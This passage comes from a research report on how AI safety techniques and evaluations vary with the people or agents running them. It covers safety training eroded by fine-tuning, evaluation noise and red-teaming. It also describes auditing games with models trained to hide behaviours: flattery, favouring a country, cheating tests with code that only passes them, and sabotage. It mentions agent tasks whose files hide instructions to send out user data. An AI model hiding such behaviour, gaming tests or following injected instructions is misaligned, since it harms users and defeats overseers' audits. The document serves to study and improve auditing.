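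People who fine-tune open models on their own computers have no such service. *SafeGene* (2026) describes a reusable add-on for them, which lowered the average success rate of attacks on fine-tuned models from 39.9% to 28.4% and left task accuracy unchanged. As with most of these methods, the results come from its inventors.

### Hard to apply or easy to undo

Preference training is hard to apply well, because poor settings can make the model worse. The engineers in this section, by contrast, damaged safety training that someone else had applied, perhaps perfectly, while they were fine-tuning the model for an unrelated purpose. Teaching them to do safety training better wouldn't have helped.

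A technique's durability is how much of its effect survives what later users ordinarily do to the model. It can vary independently of how easy the technique is to apply. Guo and colleagues gave the same Llama model extra safety training with either 256 examples or about 10,000. Neither version then gave any harmful answers on the test, so anyone comparing them before release would have rated them equally safe. They might have preferred the smaller set, which took less work and lowered the model's MMLU score by about three points less. After LoRA training on 5,000 harmless examples, the version with 256 safety examples gave harmful answers to 58.8% of requests, compared with 31.2% for the version with about 10,000. With a Qwen model the gap was smaller, 21.2% against 16.7%.

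A developer of safety training could look for such differences before release by fine-tuning each candidate on harmless data and testing it again. The results would depend on the fine-tuning chosen, so it should resemble what later users do. The settings files that Taraghi and colleagues collected would be a reasonable place to start.

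## One evaluation run by different teams

When a developer retests her model after fine-tuning, the score depends partly on how she runs the test. Even government institutes have reported scores several points apart for the same model on the same questions. Some of these gaps came from mistakes, and others from choices on which competent people can reasonably differ. Training or better software can prevent mistakes, but operators who make none may still choose differently until they agree on a rule.

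When two teams get different results from the same evaluation, showing each team the other's work usually reveals whether one made a mistake or they made different choices, because a team will correct a mistake but defend a choice.

### Where the operator's choices enter

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many public tests of AI models, examined the steps of an evaluation to find where scores diverge. Its simplest example is GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The questions and answers are fixed, so the operator only has to write the prompt around them and choose a few settings, but four widely used programs for running the test all do this differently. Two of the four tell the model to think step by step, and the default temperatures across all four range from 0 to 1.

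The choice of prompt and temperature made little difference. Across various settings, gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, scored between 74% and 80%. Each question is worth about half a percentage point, so that range amounts to about 12 questions, and Epoch AI saw similar variation when it reran the test without changing anything. For a simple test and a recent model, any sensible prompt is probably good enough.

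The scaffold matters much more. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks AI agents to fix faults in real software, switching the scaffold changed the scores of two 2025 models, GPT-5 by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. Experts can reasonably disagree about whether to use the same scaffold for every model. Using one simple scaffold throughout gives a cleaner comparison, but may understate what each model can do inside the best commercial product. An operator who adapts the scaffold to each model may end up tuning it to the test.

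Scores can also depend on which company hosts the model. Few people can run a very large model on their own computers, so most send their questions to a hosting provider, and an open model may have a dozen of these. Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond on several open models through different providers and found that scores differed between providers for every model. Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers, and some rejected requests because they had too many. One never received the setting for how hard the model should reason, so three levels of effort produced the same score.

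Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment to show how much providers can matter. For its published results, it normally reruns the test until no requests fail. A hurried operator might not notice the failures, because her program would print a score either way. If she is testing for a dangerous skill such as hacking, the failures will make the model look safer than it is.

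Even the software interface can affect the score. On tau-bench, which simulates conversations with a user, the AI company MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one that most providers support. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Both companies have a commercial reason to promote their own interfaces, but an operator who doesn't use them may underestimate the model.

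An agent's score can also depend on the computer it works on. For *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six levels of computing resources. When the system strictly enforced each task's specified limits, 5.8% of attempts failed because of the infrastructure, often because the system stopped a task for exceeding them. Without limits, 0.5% of attempts failed because of the infrastructure. The model's score was 6 points higher with the most resources than with the least.

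Raising resources to three times the specified level cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score didn't rise by more than chance could explain. Most of the gain therefore probably came above that level, where few errors were left to remove, so the extra memory and processing power seem to have helped the model solve tasks as well as preventing crashes. Terminal-Bench's developers have since used Anthropic's method to set the limits. For version 4.0, they ran the tasks with plenty of headroom and picked a level that no longer affects the score, which removes one possible source of operator error.

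Mistakes by a test's designers can also affect operators' results. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points, but the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed. A flawed test can therefore still show which model is better if everyone uses the same version. It is less useful for deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed danger threshold.

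### Three institutes test the same model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published their results in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

| Institute | GSM8K (mathematics), first result | GSM8K, after joint debugging | SQuAD2.0 (reading) |
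|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

For GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason before answering. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight, but the model appeared to make nearly three times as many errors in the Singaporean test as in the American one. The teams exchanged code, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to how long they had let the model reason and how their programs picked the final answer out of its text. The Singaporean team then corrected its score.

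Skilled people made this mistake, and they found it because two other teams had run the same test. A team working alone would have had little reason to question a score of 89.9%, which looks respectable.

Scores on SQuAD2.0 differed because the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The benchmark asks questions about a passage, including some that the passage doesn't answer. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions, while the American team asked the model to reason first and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The American and British scores differed by 9.4 points, and debugging wouldn't have closed that gap because neither team had made an error. The American score estimates what the model can do with careful prompting, and the British score estimates what it does with basic instructions.

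These differences between experts make it harder to measure the effect of inexperience. If a novice's SQuAD2.0 result were nine points below one of the institutes', her choice of prompt could explain the whole gap. A fair comparison would need several experts as well as several novices.

### A joint test of AI agents

In 2025, nine members of the network held a larger exercise on agents. They were more interested in how to test agents than in ranking models, and they kept the models anonymous. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking.

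For the part on fraud and leaks, Singapore's institute gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to send the user's data to someone else. Others were traps, such as sending a message to someone who shared a name with another contact. Two judge models and human annotators labelled each attempt safe or unsafe.

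The judges often disagreed with the humans. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, gives average disagreement rates of about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other. Across languages, the first judge's rate ranged from 15% to 36% and the second's from 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. For example, when a task asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, they classed the request as harmless. If every disagreement went in that direction, a judge with a 23% disagreement rate would pass a model on 63% of tasks when humans passed it on 40%.

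But not every disagreement was the judge's mistake. Human annotators sometimes disagreed with each other about the same attempt, and about questions such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some forced a verdict on unclear cases, while others marked them as impossible to assess. In Mandarin, both judges were stricter than the humans, contrary to the general pattern.

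The test's design may have affected the agents' behaviour too. A simulated search tool for GitHub, a code-sharing site, didn't accept GitHub's usual search commands. In at least seven of the English attempts, an agent seemed aware that it was in a simulation. One created a fake identity as asked and added a reminder to use such simulations responsibly. Seah and colleagues attribute much of this awareness to the tools' design. An evaluator who builds less convincing tools might therefore see different behaviour from the same model, even if she labels that behaviour carefully.

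### Changes that made little difference

For the part on hacking, teams from the UK, Australia and the EU tested two open models on 119 exercises. They agreed on a common set-up, with ten attempts at each exercise, and then changed one setting at a time. They analysed the results with a hierarchical statistical model, which estimates the effect of each setting while allowing for differences between tasks. Most of the changes had no clear effect. Neither rewording the agent's instructions nor removing a single tool made a significant difference. Raising the temperature lowered one model's performance but not the other's.

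The token limit caps how much text an agent can process and write. One model reached it in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder set of exercises, yet doubling it from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens led to almost no additional successes. This was because the model mostly used the extra tokens on unproductive approaches. Without this test, an evaluator might well have concluded that the limit had caused the failures.

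This doesn't show that the set-up of an agent test hardly matters. Specialists made modest changes to a set-up that already worked, whereas a beginner might accidentally make much larger ones. When the specialists removed one tool, the agent could do much of the same work with another. The exercise also covered only two models and had limited statistical power.

The specialists also missed some faults. UK AISI reports that the models ran into bugs in their virtual machines, the simulated computers they worked on, in 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the bugs may have lowered the success rates. People had to read through the transcripts to find the bugs, a step that an evaluator with little time might skip.

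The evaluator also has to decide how to count repeated attempts. On the easier set of exercises, one model had mixed results across attempts on 57% of the tasks, and the other did on 49%. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its average success rate is 20%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 89%. Someone worried about criminals who can keep trying should care about the 89%, whereas a company that wants a reliable assistant should care about the 20%.

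### Advice for new evaluators

In July 2026 the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published guidance for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* (2026) covers many of the mistakes described above. It recommends that evaluators start with small runs, keep full logs, record which provider they used, and check judge models against human labels.

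It also recommends dividing the questions into three sets. The evaluator explores with a handful of questions, tunes her prompts and settings on perhaps 70–80% of the full set, and uses the rest only for the final score. If she reported her score on the questions she had tuned on, she would be picking the luckiest of many attempts, as the inventors of a training method may do when they report their best run. The guidance calls tuning and scoring on the same questions "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can.

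To detect problems with a provider, evaluators should compare an early result with the score the model's developer published. This could have alerted a team working alone in Singapore's position. But it only works for tests that someone else has already run on the same model, so it can't help with a company's own new safety test. It could also lead people to stop looking for errors as soon as their score matches the published one, even if both are wrong.

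The guidance mostly covers tests of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave and red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour. It refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. New evaluators therefore get the most detailed help with the tests that have the clearest right answers.

### How a boundary value changed a misalignment rate

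The operator of a test of a model's behaviour may have to decide what counts as bad. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrow data makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers studying it often use a judge model to score answers from 0 to 100 for how well they fit human values. An answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent and scores below 30. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers under slightly different rules. The table shows the percentage that counted as misaligned.

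| Fine-tuning data | Judge model | Scores below 30 | Scores of 30 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | GPT-4o mini | 26.87 | 42.00 |
| Unpopular tastes in art and music | GPT-4o mini | 3.72 | 9.62 |
| Unpopular tastes in art and music | GPT-5 mini | 8.02 | 12.87 |
| Harmless answers mentioning excrement | GPT-4o mini | 3.15 | 6.78 |
| Harmless answers mentioning excrement | GPT-5 mini | 5.18 | 7.18 |

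For the model trained on legal data, the rate rose from 26.87% to 42.00% when a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned, evidently because the judge had given many answers that score. In code, the only difference is whether someone typed "<" or "<=", and a reader of the paper might never find out which.

Changing the judge also had a large effect. Under the "below 30" rule, the rate for the model trained on unpopular tastes was 3.72% with GPT-4o mini as judge and 8.02% with the other judge. This model looked worse than the one trained on answers about excrement whenever both were scored with the same judge and rule. But if two teams both used GPT-4o mini, and one scored the unpopular-tastes model with "below 30" while the other scored the excrement model with "30 or below", they would get 3.72% and 6.78% and reverse the ranking.

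A simple solution to the boundary problem, already used in some earlier studies of emergent misalignment, is to average the scores the judge model might give, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. The GPT-4o mini rates in the table are instead based on only the most likely score. If the judge gives a 60% probability to 30 and a 40% probability to 20, the most likely score is 30, right on the boundary, but the weighted average is 26. Averages rarely land exactly on 30, and with this method the rate for the model trained on legal data was 32.71% under either rule. Not every operator can use this method, because some companies don't release the probabilities, as with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

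Gupta and colleagues also found a problem that no choice of judge would solve. In 27 of the 150 scenarios in DeceptionBench, a test of whether models deceive people, at least one version of the prompt left out a fact the model needed. In one, the model was asked to show tax officials a certificate for a donation but wasn't told that nobody had made the donation. Even an evaluator who followed the instructions perfectly would wrongly count a model as deceptive for handing over the certificate.

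### When the judge decides which model looks safest

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) cut off the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and tested whether four models would admit that they lacked information. Judge models from four companies rated between 66% and 84% of a sample of 50 answers appropriate, while one independent clinician approved only 52%.

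The judges look too lenient by that standard, but a second independent clinician approved 70%. The gap between the two clinicians was 18 points, the same as the gap between the most and least lenient judges. The sample also drew on 33 different prompts, 14 of which were badly suited to the test because they could still be answered after the cut.

The judges also tended to favour models from their own company, even after Afrasyab adjusted for how lenient each judge was overall. This bias was enough to change which model looked safest. Its size is uncertain because there were so few answers, but a company that uses its own model to judge its product should probably add a judge from elsewhere.

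### What red-teamers are asked to find

The instructions for a red-teaming exercise can affect how many problems it finds. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that their instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some defined what counted as harmful, while others left that decision to the red-teamer.

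Feffer and colleagues then took five real sets of instructions and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks for each version and tried them on five models. Removing faulty responses left 20,812 results. An attack counted as successful if a judge model rated the response as usable help with something harmful.

| Instructions | Successful attacks |
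|---|---|
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

An organiser has less reason to include examples and leave out definitions than the thousands of attacks suggest. Whether a version had examples or definitions depended entirely on which of the five originals it came from, so the comparison rests on five documents, which also differed in other ways. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

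They deliberately varied the level of detail and found no rule that suited every exercise. Naming a more specific harm reduced the success rate for physical harm from 14.6% to 12.5%. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%, and the middle level had the lowest, at 16.0%.

The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the success rate nearly as much as the model under attack. A typical change of model multiplied the odds of success by about 1.31, and a typical change of harm by about 1.24. Starting from a success rate of 17%, these would raise it to about 21% and 20%, respectively. The kind of harm may matter partly because models guard against some harms better than others. Either way, readers learn little from a company's report of few successful attacks unless the company also says what it asked the attackers to look for.

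The attacker was the same AI model throughout the main experiment, and a replication with a stronger attacker found the same main patterns. These patterns are therefore effects of choice rather than skill. Human red-teamers may depend more or less on their instructions than the model did, since an expert could ignore a poor example that a beginner would copy.

### How ordinary practitioners evaluate their products

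van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who evaluate products built on language models, in organisations from tiny start-ups to very large companies. Most used models that other companies had trained. Their products included a system for writing up medical consultations, a legal research tool and a chatbot for council services. The interviews took place between February and May 2025, before the network published its guidance.

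Twelve of the 19 began with what many of them called "vibe checks", trying the product to see whether the answers felt right. One, building a tool for creative writing, ran similar prompts for different characters and scored each answer out of ten in a large spreadsheet. Seventeen collected feedback from users, and 15 consulted experts, such as lawyers who checked legal answers. Thirteen had tried automated tests, but only three were using judge models. None ran a full set of standard benchmarks on their product, and one called them "bordering on useless" for this purpose.

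Van der Maden and colleagues think this is often a sensible adaptation, though specialists might see it as a lack of skill. General benchmarks don't test what a particular product has to do, and there may be no single right answer. They have a point, since someone may well learn more about a legal research tool by using it for a few hours than from its model's score on GPQA-Diamond. But the interviews can't show how many problems the vibe checks missed. A person who tries a few dozen prompts is unlikely to see a failure that happens once in a thousand conversations, even though that failure may be the one that matters for safety.

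The results often didn't lead to improvements, and 17 of the 19 had trouble using them to change the product.

One problem was that the results didn't show what to fix. A tester told one team that its chatbot seemed patronising. The team believed her but couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the prompt, the chatbot's persona or the length of its answers. Numbers could be just as unhelpful. A low score might come from the model, the search system that supplied it with documents, or a combination of settings, and finding the cause could require a new set of tests.

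Nobody had also decided what to do about a bad result. One participant's team measured whether answers were grounded in the customer's documents. When she asked whether the team would withdraw the product if it scored badly, no one answered. Another participant described problems found so late that the company launched anyway and put off fixing them.

More skilled evaluators would help with some of this. An expert might trace a low score to the search system in an afternoon. But even if the inventors of the best evaluation ran it at a company that had already decided to launch, their findings would go unused. Their results would be worse there than in their own laboratory for a reason that has little to do with skill.

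Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, found similar obstacles when they interviewed 17 people working in or close to red-teaming in China. More than half had less than a year's experience, so the average red-teaming practitioner may be close to a beginner. But the researchers mainly found organisational problems, such as resistance to red-teamers' work.

Neither set of interviews measured how well people evaluated anything, and no study in this section gave the same safety evaluation to randomly chosen experts and non-experts. The institutes' results show that experts make mistakes and differ in their choices, but not how much worse an average practitioner would do.

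Some improvements don't depend on expertise, however. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from France's national institute for AI evaluation, which recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. The team with the grounding score could have done this in one meeting before running any tests. If no score would have made them withdraw or change the product, they could have spent the money on something else.

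## Auditing tools that investigators fail to use well

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and an investigator tries to find it. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes one game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that puts chocolate in every recipe and asks for tips. The investigator has to work out the single hidden motivation behind these and dozens of other odd behaviours.

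Auditing games can also show whether a tool fails because it produces no useful evidence or because the investigator uses it badly. In AuditBench, an AI investigator did no better with a tool called text completion than without it. When software operated the same tool for it, the investigator's success rate rose from about 35% to 58%.

### Human teams and AI investigators

Four teams of people played the Claude Haiku game in 2025, and three found the hidden motivation. Three wins in four games is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%, so the result doesn't establish how good people are at the game. Running more games is difficult because people can't play again once they know the answer, and there are few expert auditors to recruit.

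In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh every time. A single agent won 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the win rate to 42%. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers had also used the game to develop them.

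### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others depend on context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

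The researchers planted each behaviour by training a model either on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive answers or with KTO, a form of preference training that uses separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. With fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them, they produced 56 models.

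Even these specialists misapplied preference training at first. In about 11% of the KTO training examples, the target text was a user's message instead of a reply, so the models began inventing messages from the user. Sheshadri and colleagues found the error by having a language model check 11,060 transcripts for unexpected behaviour, then retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

The investigator, the Claude Haiku 4.5 agent, could always chat with the model under investigation and change its instructions. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and it won if a judge model decided that any of them matched. It investigated each model 16 times with chat alone and 16 times with each of 12 tools, for a total of 896 runs per set-up across all the models. Nine of the tools are listed below.

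- **Prefilling** lets the investigator write the opening words of the model's reply.
- **Text completion** has the model continue a piece of raw text, outside the usual chat format.
- **User sampling** has the model write the user's next message instead of its own.
- **Petri transcripts** are the 50 most suspicious of roughly 318 conversations that Petri had already held with the model.
- **Steering**, which came in two versions, changes the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to push its answers towards honesty or towards confession.
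- **The logit lens** translates activations from partway through the computation into the words they point towards.
- **Sparse autoencoders** break activations down into features, each with a label describing what it seems to represent.
- **Activation oracles** are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

The other three tools were scaffolded versions of prefilling, text completion and user sampling. In these versions, a separate copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs, and the software ran them all and returned the results. The investigator only had to call the tool, and could add a hint about what to look for.

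| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigator's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, text completion or user sampling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Scaffolded user sampling was particularly good at exposing the model that favours Anthropic researchers. The investigator rarely identified this favouritism with chat alone. But when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

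The five tools that read or change activations had mixed results. On models trained on documents and then on evasive answers, they raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations and then on evasive answers, the rate was about 34% with or without them. On the KTO models, the rate was nearly four points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

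### Why useful evidence didn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an investigator, on inputs they had chosen themselves. For text completion, they had the model continue the word "Dear" 50 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 read the output and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In a separate test, a judge model that knew the behaviour checked how much of the output was strong evidence of it. Some tools that did well in these tests didn't improve the investigator's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and consider three explanations for it.

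One problem is that the investigator underuses the tool or uses it badly. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the investigator never used it. Scaffolded text completion reliably exposed the behaviours of some document-trained models, but with the ordinary version the investigator found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. When it could prefill the model's response, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

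A tool can also distract the investigator from something it would otherwise have found. With Petri transcripts, the investigator succeeded in 41 of 64 runs at identifying a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it identified a model with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone. After reading the summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of these runs, it used its questions to check ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that it almost never raised otherwise. Honesty steering made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on the false confessions. On the document-trained models that had learned evasive answers, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points and honesty steering lowered it by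 11.

An ideal investigator would never do worse with an extra tool, because it could ignore the tool's output. With honesty steering, the investigator could still get the normal answers, and text from tools didn't count toward the 25,000-token budget. The 13-point overall drop with honesty steering is therefore strong evidence that the investigator used the tool poorly, whatever its quality.

The third explanation is that the investigator sees the right evidence but draws the wrong conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the given tests. Its sparse autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model gets much peppier as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator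 mistook it for sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Poor use of the tool has the best evidence of the three, because Sheshadri and colleagues intervened on it. When their scaffolds wrote varied inputs for the investigator, success with text completion rose by about 23 points. The copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 that wrote these inputs was no more capable than the investigator, so the investigator could presumably have written similar ones if it had tried. Some of the gain may come from extra resources, because the scaffold's writing didn't count towards the token budget. If each input took 50 tokens, writing 100 of them would have used a fifth of the investigator's budget. But a tight budget doesn't explain well why an investigator would never try the tool at all.

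### How directly this tests the question

AuditBench comes close to directly testing whether a tool that works for its developers also works for someone else. The models and their hidden behaviours stay the same, and Claude Haiku 4.5 makes the guesses, whether a tool is tested alone or given to the investigator. The main difference is whether the tool's developers or the investigator decides how to use it. The carotid comparison was less direct, because patients, surgeons and hospitals all changed between the trials and ordinary practice.

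The two tests still differ in some details. For the sparse autoencoders, for example, the developers tested the tool alone on a single prompt, while the investigator received features from 50. A judge that knows the answer may also recognise evidence that nobody else would notice, although it was instructed not to count signals that subtle. And AuditBench has no expert investigator. To measure the tools' operator sensitivity, someone as experienced as, say, Sheshadri and colleagues would have to play the same games without knowing the answers.

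The text completion results also complicate the case for judging a technique by how well it first works for average practitioners. Someone who tested only the ordinary version would have dropped it as useless, but it became the most successful tool once software generated the inputs.

### Would people make the same mistakes?

A small AI model may not use tools as a human auditor would. Bricken and colleagues warn that their agents shared some weaknesses with people but also had others, such as losing track of a long investigation, which makes it hard to conclude which tools would help human auditors. But Anthropic has used agents in audits of its own models since Claude 4, so agents' mistakes matter even if people wouldn't make them.

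Newer agents also differ from one another. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 act as Petri's auditor, with and without a real codebase to draw on when inventing scenarios. The table shows how sycophantic two coding agents seemed on average over 20 audits, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Auditor | Model under test | Without codebase | With codebase |
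|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.70 | 4.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 3.35 | 5.00 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.40 | 6.50 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 2.35 | 2.80 |

When Grok 4.5 was the auditor, DeepSeek's model looked more sycophantic than the other model with or without the codebase. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, adding the codebase reversed the order. That reversal could be chance, but adding the codebase had significantly different effects across the four pairs of auditor and model. The statistical test treated each pair as a unit, so it can't show how much of the variation was due to the auditor. Nobody had planted these behaviours, so a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate.

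Slater and colleagues also gave the auditors transcripts of the model's earlier behaviour on a related benchmark, along with the benchmark's abstract. This greatly increased how often the auditors caught models cheating on impossible coding tasks, but the abstract alone produced most of the increase. The auditors seem to have made better use of a short description of what to look for than of the transcripts, much as Claude Haiku 4.5 struggled to turn evidence into the right hypothesis.

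The best comparison between an automated auditor and a human one comes from a game at Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent held thousands of conversations with the models and wrote a report on each. Its reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then spent up to two hours with the results and classified all five models correctly.

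The agent had already collected the evidence against the other two saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but those flags got lost when it combined the summaries into an overall report. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most suspicious scores. This is one expert in one game, and the saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide what they did, but it suggests that a skilled person can get much more out of the same output. An average practitioner might well have trusted the report.

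Agents sometimes do better than people. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, an agent scored 82% at explaining what sparse autoencoder features represent, while human experts scored 58%. That task is narrower than an audit, and the scores may partly reflect how explanations are graded.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for odd behaviours in ordinary models and tested their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

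They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 conversations like this one and asked it to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It could use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary language. None of these tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone.

Poor use is a less convincing explanation here than in AuditBench. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result when models from two other companies made the predictions, and again after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising each tool's prompts and settings. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly linked the cause to the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases. Planted behaviours leave a more obvious trace. For example, if researchers train a model to guard a secret word, a tool may detect that word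 where nothing in the conversation calls for it.

The tool-to-agent gap could therefore be smaller for natural behaviours because the tools offer less evidence that an agent could fail to use. But the task in the experiment was to find the cause of a known behaviour, whereas an auditor usually has to discover the behaviour first. The experiment also excluded tools for prompting the model, since the predictor could have used them to test the edit directly. Scaffolding improved those tools the most in AuditBench. Their success may also depend on the behaviour having been planted, because user sampling and text completion can work by making a model reproduce its narrow training data.

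Some tools are of little use to anyone, even for investigating planted behaviours. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. An AI system then had to predict a model's other decisions from ten examples and the output of one tool. If the model had learned to explain its rule truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any tool that examined its internals. If it gave no explanation or a false one, tools that measure how strongly each fact affects the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. The same system used every tool identically, and the weaker tools' output mostly reflected which facts were present rather than which ones affected the decision.

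### Models that are harder to audit

How much investigators can gain by using a tool well also depends on how researchers planted and hid the behaviour. Averaged over all the set-ups in AuditBench, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models that had learned evasive answers, but in 22.2% on conversation-trained models that had learned to hide the behaviour through KTO. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two kinds of document-trained model. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the conversation-trained ones. On the conversation-trained models that used KTO, none of the 12 tool set-ups, scaffolded or not, beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine did worse.

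How strongly a model shows its behaviour doesn't fully explain these differences. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) planted harmless habits, such as recommending Italian food, in small models by several methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Activation oracles still led to the right answer 41.1% of the time for models trained on the habit directly, 16.3% for models that had learned it from another model's answers, and 10.8% for models that had acquired it during their ordinary preference training, which is probably closer to how real faults arise.

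Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many different ways. The same advice applies to studies of the people or agents using the tools. Scaffolding would look essential in a study that used only AuditBench's document-trained models, but would hardly seem to matter in one limited to conversation-trained models that were also trained with KTO to hide their behavior.

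## How to measure a method's dependence on its operator

To find out how a tool would work for different users, researchers can have several operators each apply several methods to the same tasks, more than once. Statisticians call this a crossed design. The 1983 forecasting experiment by Carbone and colleagues came close to it, but AI researchers have rarely tried anything similar. They usually vary a method's settings instead of its users, which is cheaper but leaves out much of what real users do. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing a tool on many kinds of model, but this doesn't show how it would work for different users.

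### The crossed design

In a crossed design, each score is the sum of five parts:

y = overall mean + method + operator + method-operator interaction + error

The method term is how far a method's average, over all operators, lies above or below the overall mean. The operator term is how far an operator's average, over all methods, lies above or below that same mean. The interaction is how much better or worse an operator does with a particular method than those two terms would predict. The error is chance variation between runs. Each operator has to use each method more than once, because otherwise nobody could tell the interaction from the error.

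In this hypothetical example, the inventor of method A and three other engineers each use A and a rival method, B. Each score is an average over several runs.

| Operator | Method A | Method B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's inventor | 95 | 85 | −10 |
| Engineer 1 | 80 | 84 | 4 |
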